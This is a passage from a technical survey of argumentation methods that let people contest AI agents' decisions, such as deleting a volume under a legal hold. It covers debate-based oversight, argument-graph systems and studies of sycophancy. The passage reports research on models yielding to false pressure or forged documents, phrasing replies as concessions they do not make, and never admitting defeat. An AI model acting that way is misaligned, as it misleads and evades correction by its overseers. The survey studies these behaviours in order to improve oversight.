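If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn Bob's choice and three more for the check, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input.

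Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 queries are enough for such an input, however complex the problem is. That figure is a little optimistic because their upper bound grows with the size of the computation, though very slowly. They prove that a number of queries proportional to log *n* is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

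Bits are a poor measure of a person's time, however. An engineer can check one logical operation in seconds, but might need all afternoon to check whether 90 days without a read shows that a volume is unused. A person may also struggle to follow a debate even when each step is easy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. Such a judge can still be effective in theory, but they suspect a real one would make more mistakes.

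The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters with limited computing power. In its protocol, Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and Bob picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a person can judge the last claim directly.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it don't. Bob can therefore check one of the papers she counts, chosen at random, and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding that it doesn't support the claim.

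With three such layers, the chance falls to one in 64. Bob would need about 190 attempts, each ending with a human judgment, to be 95% sure of exposing a false claim. That is far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at every level, but it is a lot of work for one decision. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

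Their protocol also requires Alice's case not to depend too heavily on any single claim. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can win by pointing out that one mistake would reverse the result. The case for deleting a volume has the same weakness. If it needs thirty premises and one is false, checking a premise at random has a one in thirty chance of finding the false one, while the lawyer who already knows about the legal hold can go straight to the false premise.

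## Language models that build the argument graph

A solver can evaluate a graph of arguments in seconds, but few engineers or lawyers would draw one. A language model can build the graph instead. In most recent systems, a language model writes and scores the arguments, a fixed algorithm computes the result, and a person may edit the graph and rerun the algorithm. The algorithm always gives the same result for the same graph. If the result is wrong, the error comes from the arguments, links or scores that the model supplied, or from the formula that the designer chose.

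### From a claim to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced ArgLLM, which many later systems build on. It decides whether a claim is true or false. For the claim "the agent should delete this volume", it would work like this:

1. Generation. One prompt asks the model for a single short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. An optional second layer does the same for each of these two arguments, which makes seven in all, counting the claim.
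2. Scoring. The model states how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%, and this becomes the argument's base score. The claim itself either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a score from the model too.
3. Evaluation. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

Suppose the model supports deletion with "nobody has read the volume in 90 days", scored 0.8, and attacks it with "somebody may need the data later", scored 0.4. The claim that the volume should be deleted then moves from a neutral score to 0.70.

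Freedman and colleagues turned three sets of exam-style questions into true-or-false claims and tested 500 from each, half of them true. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two of the models, with one layer of arguments. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before it answers.

| Claims about | Model | Asked directly | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, start scored by model |
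|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and dataset. When the model set the starting score, the one-layer version beat direct questioning in eight combinations, tied in four and lost in ten. They reasonably describe this as comparable performance, with the added benefit of an explanation.

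But much of that performance doesn't come from the arguments. Starting each claim at 0.5 instead of the model's own score lowered accuracy by about six points on average. Another baseline asked the model for its confidence in the claim without any arguments, and its average accuracy was within half a point of ArgLLM's. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. By the DF-QuAD formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised it by only 0.04.

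### What the contestability proofs guarantee

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a contestable system should have. Both rely on dividing the arguments into those for the claim and those against it. An argument is for the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is for the claim.

- Base score contestability: raising the base score of an argument for the claim never makes the claim weaker, and raising the score of one against it never makes the claim stronger.
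- Argument relation contestability: the same holds for adding a new argument for or against the claim.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties on the tree-shaped graphs that ArgLLM builds. Free-form chat does not have this guarantee. If the lawyer adds the legal hold as an attack with a score of 0.9, the case for deletion drops from 0.70 to 0.43, and anyone can check why.

The guarantee covers the direction of the change, not its size. Under DF-QuAD, an objection may have no effect, as with the saturated arguments described earlier. Quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of the guarantee that rule this out. The guarantee also holds for false objections.

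A high starting score for the claim can make the decision much harder to correct. Suppose the model scores the deletion claim itself at 0.9. With the same two arguments, the claim ends at 0.94, and the lawyer's objection only lowers it to 0.77. Even a hold scored at 1 would leave it at 0.72, so the agent would still delete the volume. The model also gives no reasons for the 0.9, so the lawyer has no premise to dispute and can only say that the number is too high. ArgLLM was usually more accurate when the model scored the claim, but a neutral start looks better for an agent that deletes things.

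### Retrieved evidence, panels of models and final judges

ArgLLM's arguments come from what the model learned in training. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program first looks for relevant passages. Each passage becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5. The model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system discards the irrelevant ones. The model then lists the pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and these links run in both directions. The system computes the result using quadratic energy semantics. If no relevant passages remain, it prompts the model directly.

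A user can dispute a passage's score or its label. On two fact-checking datasets, ArgRAG was more accurate than ordinary RAG with all three models tested. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, it reached 89.8% accuracy on health claims, compared with 67.0% for ordinary RAG and 83.8% for the model without passages.

The links between passages matter here. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) adapts ArgRAG to a task where each source only names an answer. The adapted version weights sources equally and has no links between them, so it always returns the answer that most sources give, as a vote count would. In the storage case, it would follow five copies of an outdated inventory over one court order.

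*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles questions with several possible answers. Three copies of a model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, then they argue for and against the proposals. Another copy, the orchestrator, scores the arguments. The system builds one tree for each proposed answer and picks the answer with the highest final strength.

ARGORA explains a choice by removing one link at a time and recomputing the result. In the example with a neutral start, deletion has a strength of 0.43 with the legal hold and 0.70 without it, so the hold's impact is −0.27. An objector could use these figures to find the most influential argument, which is valuable in a large graph, though that argument need not be the mistaken one.

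Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with GPT-4o mini on seven benchmark tasks. When the experts disagreed, computing the strengths changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong on six of the seven tasks. On questions about common misconceptions, ARGORA's accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 82.6% for the best simpler method. On medical questions, a majority vote of three direct answers did slightly better than the argument graph.

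In ArgLLM, ArgRAG and ARGORA, argument strengths determine the answer, except when ArgRAG uses its fallback or ARGORA applies an override. In two other systems, a language model makes the final decision. LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang, Li and colleagues presented in 2025, extracts rules and preferences between them, computes a grounded extension and passes it to a model that writes the answer. ArgCheck, a 2026 fact-checking system by Chen, Lv and colleagues, collects evidence, ranks it by source and uses grounded semantics to select the evidence that a model then judges. Han and colleagues group both systems with their own fact-checking method.

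This arrangement lets the final model make up for a poor graph, but it weakens the objector's position because the model could still recommend deletion after the lawyer has defeated every argument for it. The contestability proofs cover only the solver, so a company that wants the dispute to decide the outcome shouldn't let a model overrule the solver in favour of deletion.

### Predicting who won a debate

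Han and colleagues compared these methods using a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected 2,186 true-or-false questions about the outcomes of real disputes. These included whether a reply changed someone's mind on a web forum, which side won over more of a debate audience, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. The researchers removed any text that gave away the result.

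They also used a decision model, which returns a score for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Their own method for debates, Qnt-Arg, differs from ArgLLM in three ways. It prompts the language model to argue from the position of each person who spoke, scores an argument's validity separately from its relevance to its target, and takes the claim's starting score from the decision model.

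| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model, asked directly | 74.38 |
| Language model, chain of thought | 75.62 |
| Language model, majority of five answers | 76.44 |
| Decision model, asked directly | 76.99 |
| ArgLLM, one layer | 65.69 |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64 |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 78.32 |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41 |

Adding ArgLLM's arguments made the model about nine points worse, partly because Han and colleagues ran ArgLLM with a neutral start, which had also lowered accuracy in the original experiments. Their ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, help explain the rest of the drop.

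Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.75% with a neutral start of 0.5, to 76.72% with a single score for validity and relevance, and to 72.37% with both changes. The version with both changes scores arguments the same way as ArgLLM and has the same starting value, but it did almost eight points better than ArgLLM. That gap probably reflects where the arguments came from and how many there were. This suggests that graphs work better when they contain the reasons of people in the dispute, which is encouraging for correction by argument.

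But the version with a neutral start, which relies on the arguments alone, scored only 74.75%, less than half a percentage point above the language model's plain answer and about two points below the decision model. The full method scored 1.42 points above the decision model, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186.

Another result supports leaving the calculation to an algorithm. Han and colleagues found that the formula was more accurate than a language model deciding from the same graph, with all its scores and links. The model's accuracy was 75.07% with the graph and 73.92% with only the text of the arguments. Counting the speakers on each side gave 71.82%.

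The gains came mostly from cases where the decision model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33, which lowered accuracy by 0.63 points. These figures imply about 1,270 such cases, more than half of the total, so the remaining 900 or so must have had a net gain of about 39 correct answers.

A company could save money by having its agent build a graph only when it is unsure, but it would be a mistake to stop accepting objections to confident decisions. The 33 new errors came from arguments that a model generated from a transcript it had already seen, whereas a lawyer who knows about a court order has information that the agent lacked. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether such information exists.

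For most of the questions in these tests, the right answer depends on who persuaded an audience, a forum user or a panel of judges. In one case, Qnt-Arg correctly predicted that a debate audience would move towards allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The point of two generated rebuttals was that emotional stories may only reinforce existing opposition. That is a sensible point about rhetoric, but it doesn't show whether sport should allow the drugs. A method could do well on such questions and still be poor at telling whether a volume is in use.

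### Checking facts against conflicting sources

For fact-checking, Han and colleagues built a second method, Qlt-Arg, which uses grounded semantics. A language model finds pairs of retrieved passages that contradict each other, and a decision model scores each passage's credibility. In each contradictory pair, the more credible passage attacks the less credible one, and passages with equal scores don't attack each other. The language model then receives all the passages, their scores and a list of those in the grounded extension, and answers the question.

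One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline said it did, but the article beneath it said that vomiting had torn the oesophagus, as did a correction by another outlet. The decision model gave the article's text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. The model had answered "yes" when given the passages alone, but with this added information it correctly answered "no".

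Such useful conflicts were uncommon. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% of cases on the CONFACT dataset, 82% on AVeriTeC and 94% on DeepFact-Bench. A grounded extension never contains two arguments that conflict, so the graphs in those cases had no attacks. The percentages don't show whether the passages agreed, or whether the model missed contradictions or gave both sides the same score.

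Han and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses the graph only if it excludes at least one passage, and otherwise uses ordinary RAG. The table shows accuracy with ten passages.

| Method | CONFACT (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | DeepFact-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 78.23 | 78.00 | 83.00 |
| ArgRAG | 68.69 | 62.31 | 79.50 |
| Qlt-Arg for every question | 80.33 | 77.89 | 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg only if it excludes a passage | 78.40 | 80.50 | 84.00 |

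With the fallback, the method beat ordinary RAG by 0.17 to 3.08 points, both here and with five passages. The idea for the fallback came from analysing the same datasets, so its gains may be slightly overstated. Using the graph for every question was better than ordinary RAG on CONFACT but worse on the other two datasets.

ArgRAG performed worse than ordinary RAG in all six settings, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models and datasets, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Newer models may be better at weighing conflicting passages themselves, which would leave fewer errors for the algorithm to correct.

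An ablation on CONFACT is relevant to systems in which a model makes the final decision. The model's accuracy was 78.23% when it was told neither which passages the solver had accepted nor the credibility scores. Accuracy fell to 76.72% with the accepted passages alone, and rose to 78.52% with the scores alone and 80.33% with both. The solver's result helped only when the model also had the scores, which are part of the basis for that result.

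### Accuracy without an objector

None of these accuracy figures measures correction. In each benchmark, a program supplies the question and any documents, models supply the arguments, and the researchers compare the answer with a label. The lawyer's only contribution is a fact that the system lacks, and nobody in these benchmarks supplies one.

A system that is less accurate at first could still end up more accurate after people object to its answers. ArgLLM's one-layer version was wrong on about 34% of the debate questions, compared with 26% for the plain model. If people could use its graph to correct a quarter of its errors without making any correct answers wrong, it would be about as accurate as the plain model. But people can also argue with a plain model in a chat, so a fair comparison would need to allow objections to both.

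Published examples show that editing scores can change a system's verdict. In one from Freedman and colleagues, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 produced the correct verdict. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user checks the quality of the studies, then lowers the score of one supporting passage from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises that of the attacking passage to 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.46, so ArgRAG rejects it. The researchers chose the edits in both cases, so the examples don't show whether an ordinary user would have found them.

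ARGORA comes closer to a test with a simulated user. A judge model reads a summary of the discussion, without the graph or its scores, and assigns a confidence to each answer. If the judge's top answer differs from the graph's and its confidence is high enough, the system looks for a single link whose removal would change the graph's answer to match, while changing the other strengths as little as possible.

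Under DF-QuAD, these edits produced a net gain of two correct answers in 2,454 questions. They lost one on one benchmark, gained two on another and one on a third, and left accuracy unchanged on the other four. The judge had little to add because it was a copy of the same model and read much the same discussion. It also gave a preferred answer without an objection, and the program then found a link to cut. Like the earlier search for weights, this can produce the desired answer without finding a mistake.

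Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, built a web interface for editing the argument graph. Users can move a slider to change an argument's score, add attackers and supporters, upload documents, or type an objection into a chat, which the system turns into an argument. The interface allows at most two layers to avoid overloading users, but with four attackers and four supporters per argument, the graph still has 73 arguments, counting the claim. The short demonstration paper does not report a user study. Freedman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both left human evaluation to future work.

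An edit in ArgLLM or ArgRAG also changes only one case, but Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval so that an edit carries over to later cases.

A proper test of correction would give people wrong decisions, along with a true fact that the system lacks, and count how often the decision changes. It would also give them correct decisions, along with a false but plausible objection, and count how often the decision stays the same. The second count is needed because a system could score perfectly on the first by giving in to everybody.

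### Errors in building the graph

Each step a model performs can introduce an error before anyone objects, and errors can build up across steps. Vasileiou and colleagues cite an experiment on preparing argumentative essays in which language models did well on the separate subtasks but worse when they performed them in sequence.

Missing arguments are the most likely problem for the storage agent. By default, ArgLLM generates one argument on each side, but there were three objections to the deletion. A model that has never seen the legal register will probably write something generic about backups. ArgRAG can use the register if the search program retrieves it, but it treats each passage as a single argument. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a passage may contain several arguments, even contradictory ones. An email that reads "the hold expired in June, but a judge renewed it in July" would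 get one label, which would capture only half of its meaning.

A system's built-in filter can also discard a good argument. ARGORA drops arguments whose wording is too similar to those already in the graph, because near-duplicates push strengths towards their limits and make it hard to see which argument mattered. But "the hold has not expired" differs from "the hold has expired" by only one word, so such a filter could drop the reply the lawyer needs.

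Wrong links do more damage than missing ones. Suppose ArgRAG has three passages about the volume, two supporting deletion and one attacking it, with no links between them. The claim's strength is 0.60, but if the model mislabels one supporting passage as an attack, the strength falls to 0.40 and the verdict flips. In Qlt-Arg, a scoring error can have the same effect, since the credibility scores determine which passage attacks which. If the decision model had scored the headline about the pepper as more credible than the article, the direction of the attack would have been reversed.

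The system can make the same mistake with the objection itself. If the lawyer types a message about the hold into a chat and the system files it as a supporter of deletion, deletion's strength in the earlier example rises from 0.70 to 0.79 instead of falling to 0.43. The contestability proofs still hold, but they now work against the lawyer, because raising the message's score to emphasise the point would make deletion even more likely.

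Scores are the least stable part of the graph. Freedman and colleagues found that the accuracy of both ArgLLM and the simpler methods varied widely with the wording of the prompts. ArgRAG's full graph was more accurate than a version without links between passages, but its results varied more when the researchers reworded the prompts. ArgRAG did worse when it used the search program's relevance scores as base scores than when it gave every passage 0.5.

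Researchers have tried several ways to improve argument scoring. *ART* (2026) has a model compare arguments in pairs, as in a tournament, so that it doesn't have to score each one in isolation. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models and has an outside model score them. However, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that asking the model directly for its confidence worked better than considerably more complex methods.

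Instability is a particular problem for an objector because the model may write a different graph each time it runs. The lawyer might correct an argument's score on Monday and find on Tuesday that the argument no longer exists. The company should therefore save the graph when the dispute begins and rerun only the solver after each edit. Vasileiou and colleagues also want every argument linked to its source text so that people can check it. The easiest safeguard may be to show the lawyer, before computing anything, that the system has filed the objection as an attack on "delete the volume" and ask whether that is right.

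## Language models as parties to a dialogue game

If the lawyer would rather argue with the agent in ordinary sentences than edit a graph, a language model has to play the agent's part. In *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, Xydis, Castagna and colleagues distinguish one-way systems, which let a user query a program's reasoning, from two-way systems, which also let the user change the knowledge the program reasons from. The lawyer needs a two-way system to correct the agent's decision.

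Suppose the lawyer types, "Isn't there a legal hold on this one?" To answer under a protocol such as Prakken's, the model has to do four things:

1. Recognise the move. The sentence could be a neutral question or a polite argument against the deletion.
2. Update the commitment stores. An argument commits the lawyer to the existence of a hold, while a question commits the lawyer to nothing.
3. Choose a legal reply, such as asking for evidence of the hold or arguing that it has expired.
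4. Concede if it has no good reply.

Older dialogue programs had little trouble conceding, because a program with a fixed set of rules and facts either finds an argument or doesn't. A language model can almost always write another plausible reply, so it rarely has to concede for lack of one.

### Debates under Prakken's rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models debate under rules adapted from Prakken's. The platform uses the five moves described earlier (claims, challenges, arguments, concessions and retractions) and adds neutral questions. Participants write up to five sentences per turn. A language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves, and further model calls update the commitment stores. A debate ends when somebody concedes the opponent's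 opening claim or retracts their own. It is a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part.

The participants were 13 computer science students and three language models, and each model had three configurations. The simplest has the rules in its prompt. In the second, a protocol reasoner lists the legal kinds of reply, other components write three candidate sentences for each kind, and a final component picks the most persuasive sentence. The third also retrieves examples from a database of political arguments. The participants held 192 debates: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. Every debate was about British government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right.

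Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 participants formally, by the results of the debates, and by perceived persuasiveness. The persuasiveness ranking uses 9,702 judgements by crowdworkers, who compared speakers in four-turn excerpts from different debates. In both rankings, each participant has a fitted strength θ, and the probability of *i* beating *j* is e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

The models took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places (the paper's text says six, but its ranking lists five). That student was only 15th for perceived persuasiveness, and the student the crowd found least persuasive of all came tenth in the formal ranking. The two rankings order roughly 88 of the 231 possible pairs differently.

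| Model | Rules in the prompt | Protocol reasoner | Protocol reasoner and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd perceived, 4th formal | 5th perceived, 11th formal | 1st perceived, 13th formal |
| Grok 3 | 9th perceived, 12th formal | 4th perceived, 3rd formal | 2nd perceived, 14th formal |
| Mistral Medium | 8th perceived, 2nd formal | 7th perceived, 8th formal | 6th perceived, 5th formal |

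Robinson and colleagues conclude that rhetorical fluency and formal strength don't necessarily go together. The rankings support that, but the models weren't bad at the formal game. Their average formal rank was 8, and the students' was about 14.

The formal ranking may also be a poor measure of good argument. In PERSUASIO, the loser is whoever concedes or retracts the opening claim, whereas Prakken's system works out which moves are in and which are out. Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, so a model that never admitted defeat could not lose. The prompts made this worse by ranking concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in their willingness to concede, and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator.

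Mistral Medium also never debated a person, so its second place comes from games against other models. The study covers one topic and has no significance tests, and all three models were old by late 2026. The debates differed greatly from the storage dispute, because the students were defending assigned political positions and neither side had a fact, like the legal hold, that should have ended the argument.

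### Recognising moves

Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling step separately on 60 sentences, about ten for each move, with the two preceding turns as context. All three models had a macro-F1 score of 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and the score is the average across moves of a measure combining precision and recall. Much of the error came from confusing challenges with neutral questions. Without challenges in the test, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78.

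Mistaking a challenge for a neutral question could decide the storage dispute, because only a challenge makes the agent the losing side for the moment. If the engineer writes "What makes you think the log is complete?" and the model labels it a neutral question, the claim that the agent should delete the volume still stands. The labelling prompt also treats any sentence containing "why" as a challenge, which would include "I can see why you'd delete it."

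Better instructions may help. Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, gave GPT-4o and Claude full annotation guidelines for three tasks on Swedish texts, and both did about as well as human annotators, though people often agree only moderately on such labels. A simpler solution is to let the engineer choose "challenge" from a menu before typing, so that the type of move doesn't have to be inferred from the text.

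The agent's own sentences are hard to label too. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when a user states something false, language models tend to obscure their disagreement behind affirmative phrasing. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), the small model OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a conceding phrase such as "You're right", yet abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. Software that took those words literally would usually record a concession the model hadn't made. The agent should therefore state its move in a separate field, and the protocol should treat that field as binding, regardless of the accompanying text.

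### Keeping up a debate without following it

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested whether models that debate well also understand the structure of a debate. They collected 51 debates. In 28 of them, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which had the rules of an educational debating protocol in its prompt. Another 10 were between a person and ordinary ChatGPT, and 13 were between models.

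De Wynter and Yuan had to revise the rules before the model was an acceptable opponent. In early trials it sometimes questioned every statement the user made, and the original protocol didn't cover concessions well enough, so they limited the number of questions and added instructions about when to concede. The prompt still told the model to argue against the user whenever it knew arguments for both sides, which is useful for debating practice but would be a very bad instruction for a storage agent.

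People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates against the model with the protocol, and in one of the 10 against ChatGPT. But only 11% of those who faced the model with the protocol said they had changed their position, so most of the people who conceded seem not to have been persuaded. A company shouldn't take a lawyer's concession as proof of agreement either, since the lawyer may just have run out of time.

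Five professional annotators then labelled features of the arguments in the transcripts, such as whether each had reasons and whether those reasons were relevant. Four other models did the same task. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.86. No model averaged above 0.27 with them, although GPT-4o reached about 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. The models also chose winners inconsistently, picking the player they had given the most points in 55% of debates on average, compared with 73% for people.

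De Wynter and Yuan take this to mean that the models don't understand the debates. That is a strong conclusion to draw from labels, particularly as Lindahl got much better results on other annotation tasks. The models are also old now. Even the annotators agreed poorly on who won, with a kappa of 0.41. But the results count against letting a model decide whether it has lost, which is how PERSUASIO settles its debates.

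### Yielding to the right objections

Concession matters more for correction than the other three tasks. A useful agent accepts sound objections and rejects unsound ones, and *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measures this with two rates. *U* is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a correct suggestion, and *F* is the share of right answers that it abandons after an incorrect one. The difference, *U* − *F*, measures how selectively the model concedes.

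The difference between how often an agent yields to correct objections and how often it yields to incorrect ones isn't enough to judge the agent. An agent that yields to 90% of correct objections and 60% of incorrect ones scores 0.3, and so does one that yields to 40% and 10%. For deleting data, the first agent is much safer, because yielding to an incorrect objection usually wastes only some storage. For approving refunds, where yielding to an incorrect objection loses money, the second might be better.

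The simplest experiments challenge an answer without giving a reason. Lee asked small models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded the final answer after a short or long reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested simple, authoritative, emotional and social pressure. The table gives results from both studies.

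| Experiment | Model | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, replies of up to 96 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Lee, replies of up to 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 13.6 | 43.2 |
| Lee, replies of up to 96 tokens | Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 21.8 |
| Lee, replies of up to 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-8B | 12.6 | 43.1 |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* | Qwen | 41.8 | 12.5 |
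| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* | Llama | 43.1 | 14.0 |

When given room to reason, Lee's models corrected far more of their mistakes and abandoned about as many right answers as before, or slightly more. The other two models mostly gave in. The experiments used different models and wording, so reply length may not explain the whole difference.

Whether a bare challenge helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then Lee gives the change in accuracy as

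Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The challenge helps only when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. If a storage agent had the same *c* and *k* and about 95% of its deletions were correct, asking "are you sure?" about every one would lower its accuracy to about 84%. Under a persuasion protocol, "are you sure?" should count as a challenge, which the agent can answer by giving its grounds.

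An objector who supplies an answer has much more effect than one who only disagrees. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what the user does, such as disagreeing, from the answer the user offers. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers when the question was repeated. Further repetition corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The models also moved toward plausible wrong answers when the user stated them. The user gave no reasons in either case, so the models were yielding to the answer rather than to an argument.

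That is a problem for an engineer who doubts the log but can't name the missing service. Lee's bare challenges worked better, probably because the correct option was already on the screen and the model could work through the question at length, while Tran's protocol called for short answers.

Evidence had a similar effect in Tran's experiments. Adding a retrieved sentence to the conversation corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% under the main scoring method when it didn't. Sentences that lacked the answer also overturned up to 70% of correct answers in one setting, so an irrelevant document can do harm even when it supports no party's position.

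Disputes often set a person's word against a record. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes such a case, in which the user asserts one wrong answer and a deliberately false document supports another. An unmodified model followed the document 44.0% of the time, the user 22.5% of the time, and neither in the remaining third of its answers. The benchmark counts following the document as correct, so a high score shows that a model prefers documents to assertions. Such a model would also be easy to fool with a forged notice that the hold had expired.

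Newer and larger models seem more selective about which commitments they give up. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Sonnet 5 and two Gemini Flash models gave up wrong commitments more often than right ones under pressure from a fairly confident user, by 22 to 35 percentage points. A Haiku model gave up right commitments more often, by 16.5 points, but it gave up wrong ones more often when the user only expressed doubt. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases.

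*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models under stronger pressure. When Sonnet and Opus had access to the original source, they rejected a confident wrong value in every trial, and they resisted four turns of pressure or a fabricated source in at least 90% of trials. A model with 8 billion parameters resisted in at most 27%. But without the source, Opus accepted even a correct value in only 22% of trials and declined to answer in the rest. If the storage agent behaved like this, it would probably leave the volume untouched, which is fine. But it might also refuse to move the volume to an archive on the lawyer's word alone, so the lawyer should attach the court order.

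Nearly all these experiments vary whether the objector's answer is right, but hardly any vary the quality of the reasoning. An objector can reach the right answer through a bad argument, and an agent that accepts both may apply the same argument to the next volume.

### Making models less compliant

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model harder to correct. Lee tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest setting cut the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering Llama-3-8B against sycophancy also reduced its agreement with true statements. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing parts of the model reduced both helpful and harmful changes of answer in nearly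 every condition.

He et al. got a better trade-off between resisting user pressure and updating on evidence by treating the two differently. They prompt the model to quote the parts of its input that are user pressure and the parts that are relevant information, then weaken its attention to the pressure and strengthen its attention to the information. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed wrong claims from the user 6.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% under the best alternative method, and updated on documents slightly more often.

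A model can mistake the lawyer's true objection for pressure. If the lawyer says "There's a hold on that volume, don't touch it" without attaching a document, the model has only a user's assertion. A model that labelled this assertion as pressure would give less attention to the one fact that should stop the deletion.

### Asking the model to follow the rules, or enforcing them

A company can write the protocol into the agent's prompt or have separate software enforce it. Prompts look unreliable for this purpose. Lee's system prompt told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the model still changed 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% before. That difference is too small to count as an effect.

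*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) compared advice and computed facts as ways to correct a game-playing model. In six of eight costly mistakes, the model had found a useful rule and then misread evidence already in its own tool output. Five sentences of advice to check its work didn't improve its next step, but a software-generated note stating the missed fact did. For the storage agent, such a note might be "the engineer's challenge about the log is still unanswered". The benefit may not last over whole games, where a package that included such notes raised the average score only from 18.84 to 19.19, well within the margin of error.

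PERSUASIO offers a rough comparison too, because its protocol reasoner uses a fixed procedure to determine which kinds of reply are legal. Adding the reasoner, along with the components that write and choose sentences, moved Grok 3 up nine places in the formal ranking but GPT-4o down seven and Mistral Medium down six. This is little evidence about enforcement, since the ranking measures who won, not how often the players broke the rules. The reasoner also depends on a model's labels, so it can enforce the wrong rule when a label is wrong.

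Software is better suited to keeping the commitment stores, rejecting illegal replies, and working out from the recorded moves whether the agent is losing, so the agent never has to admit it. But software can't tell a good reason from an empty one. If the engineer challenges the log and the model replies that the log is complete since "monitoring confirms it", the reply is legal. The company could require the agent to cite a record for every premise, and software could retrieve the record, but somebody would still have to check that it supports the premise.

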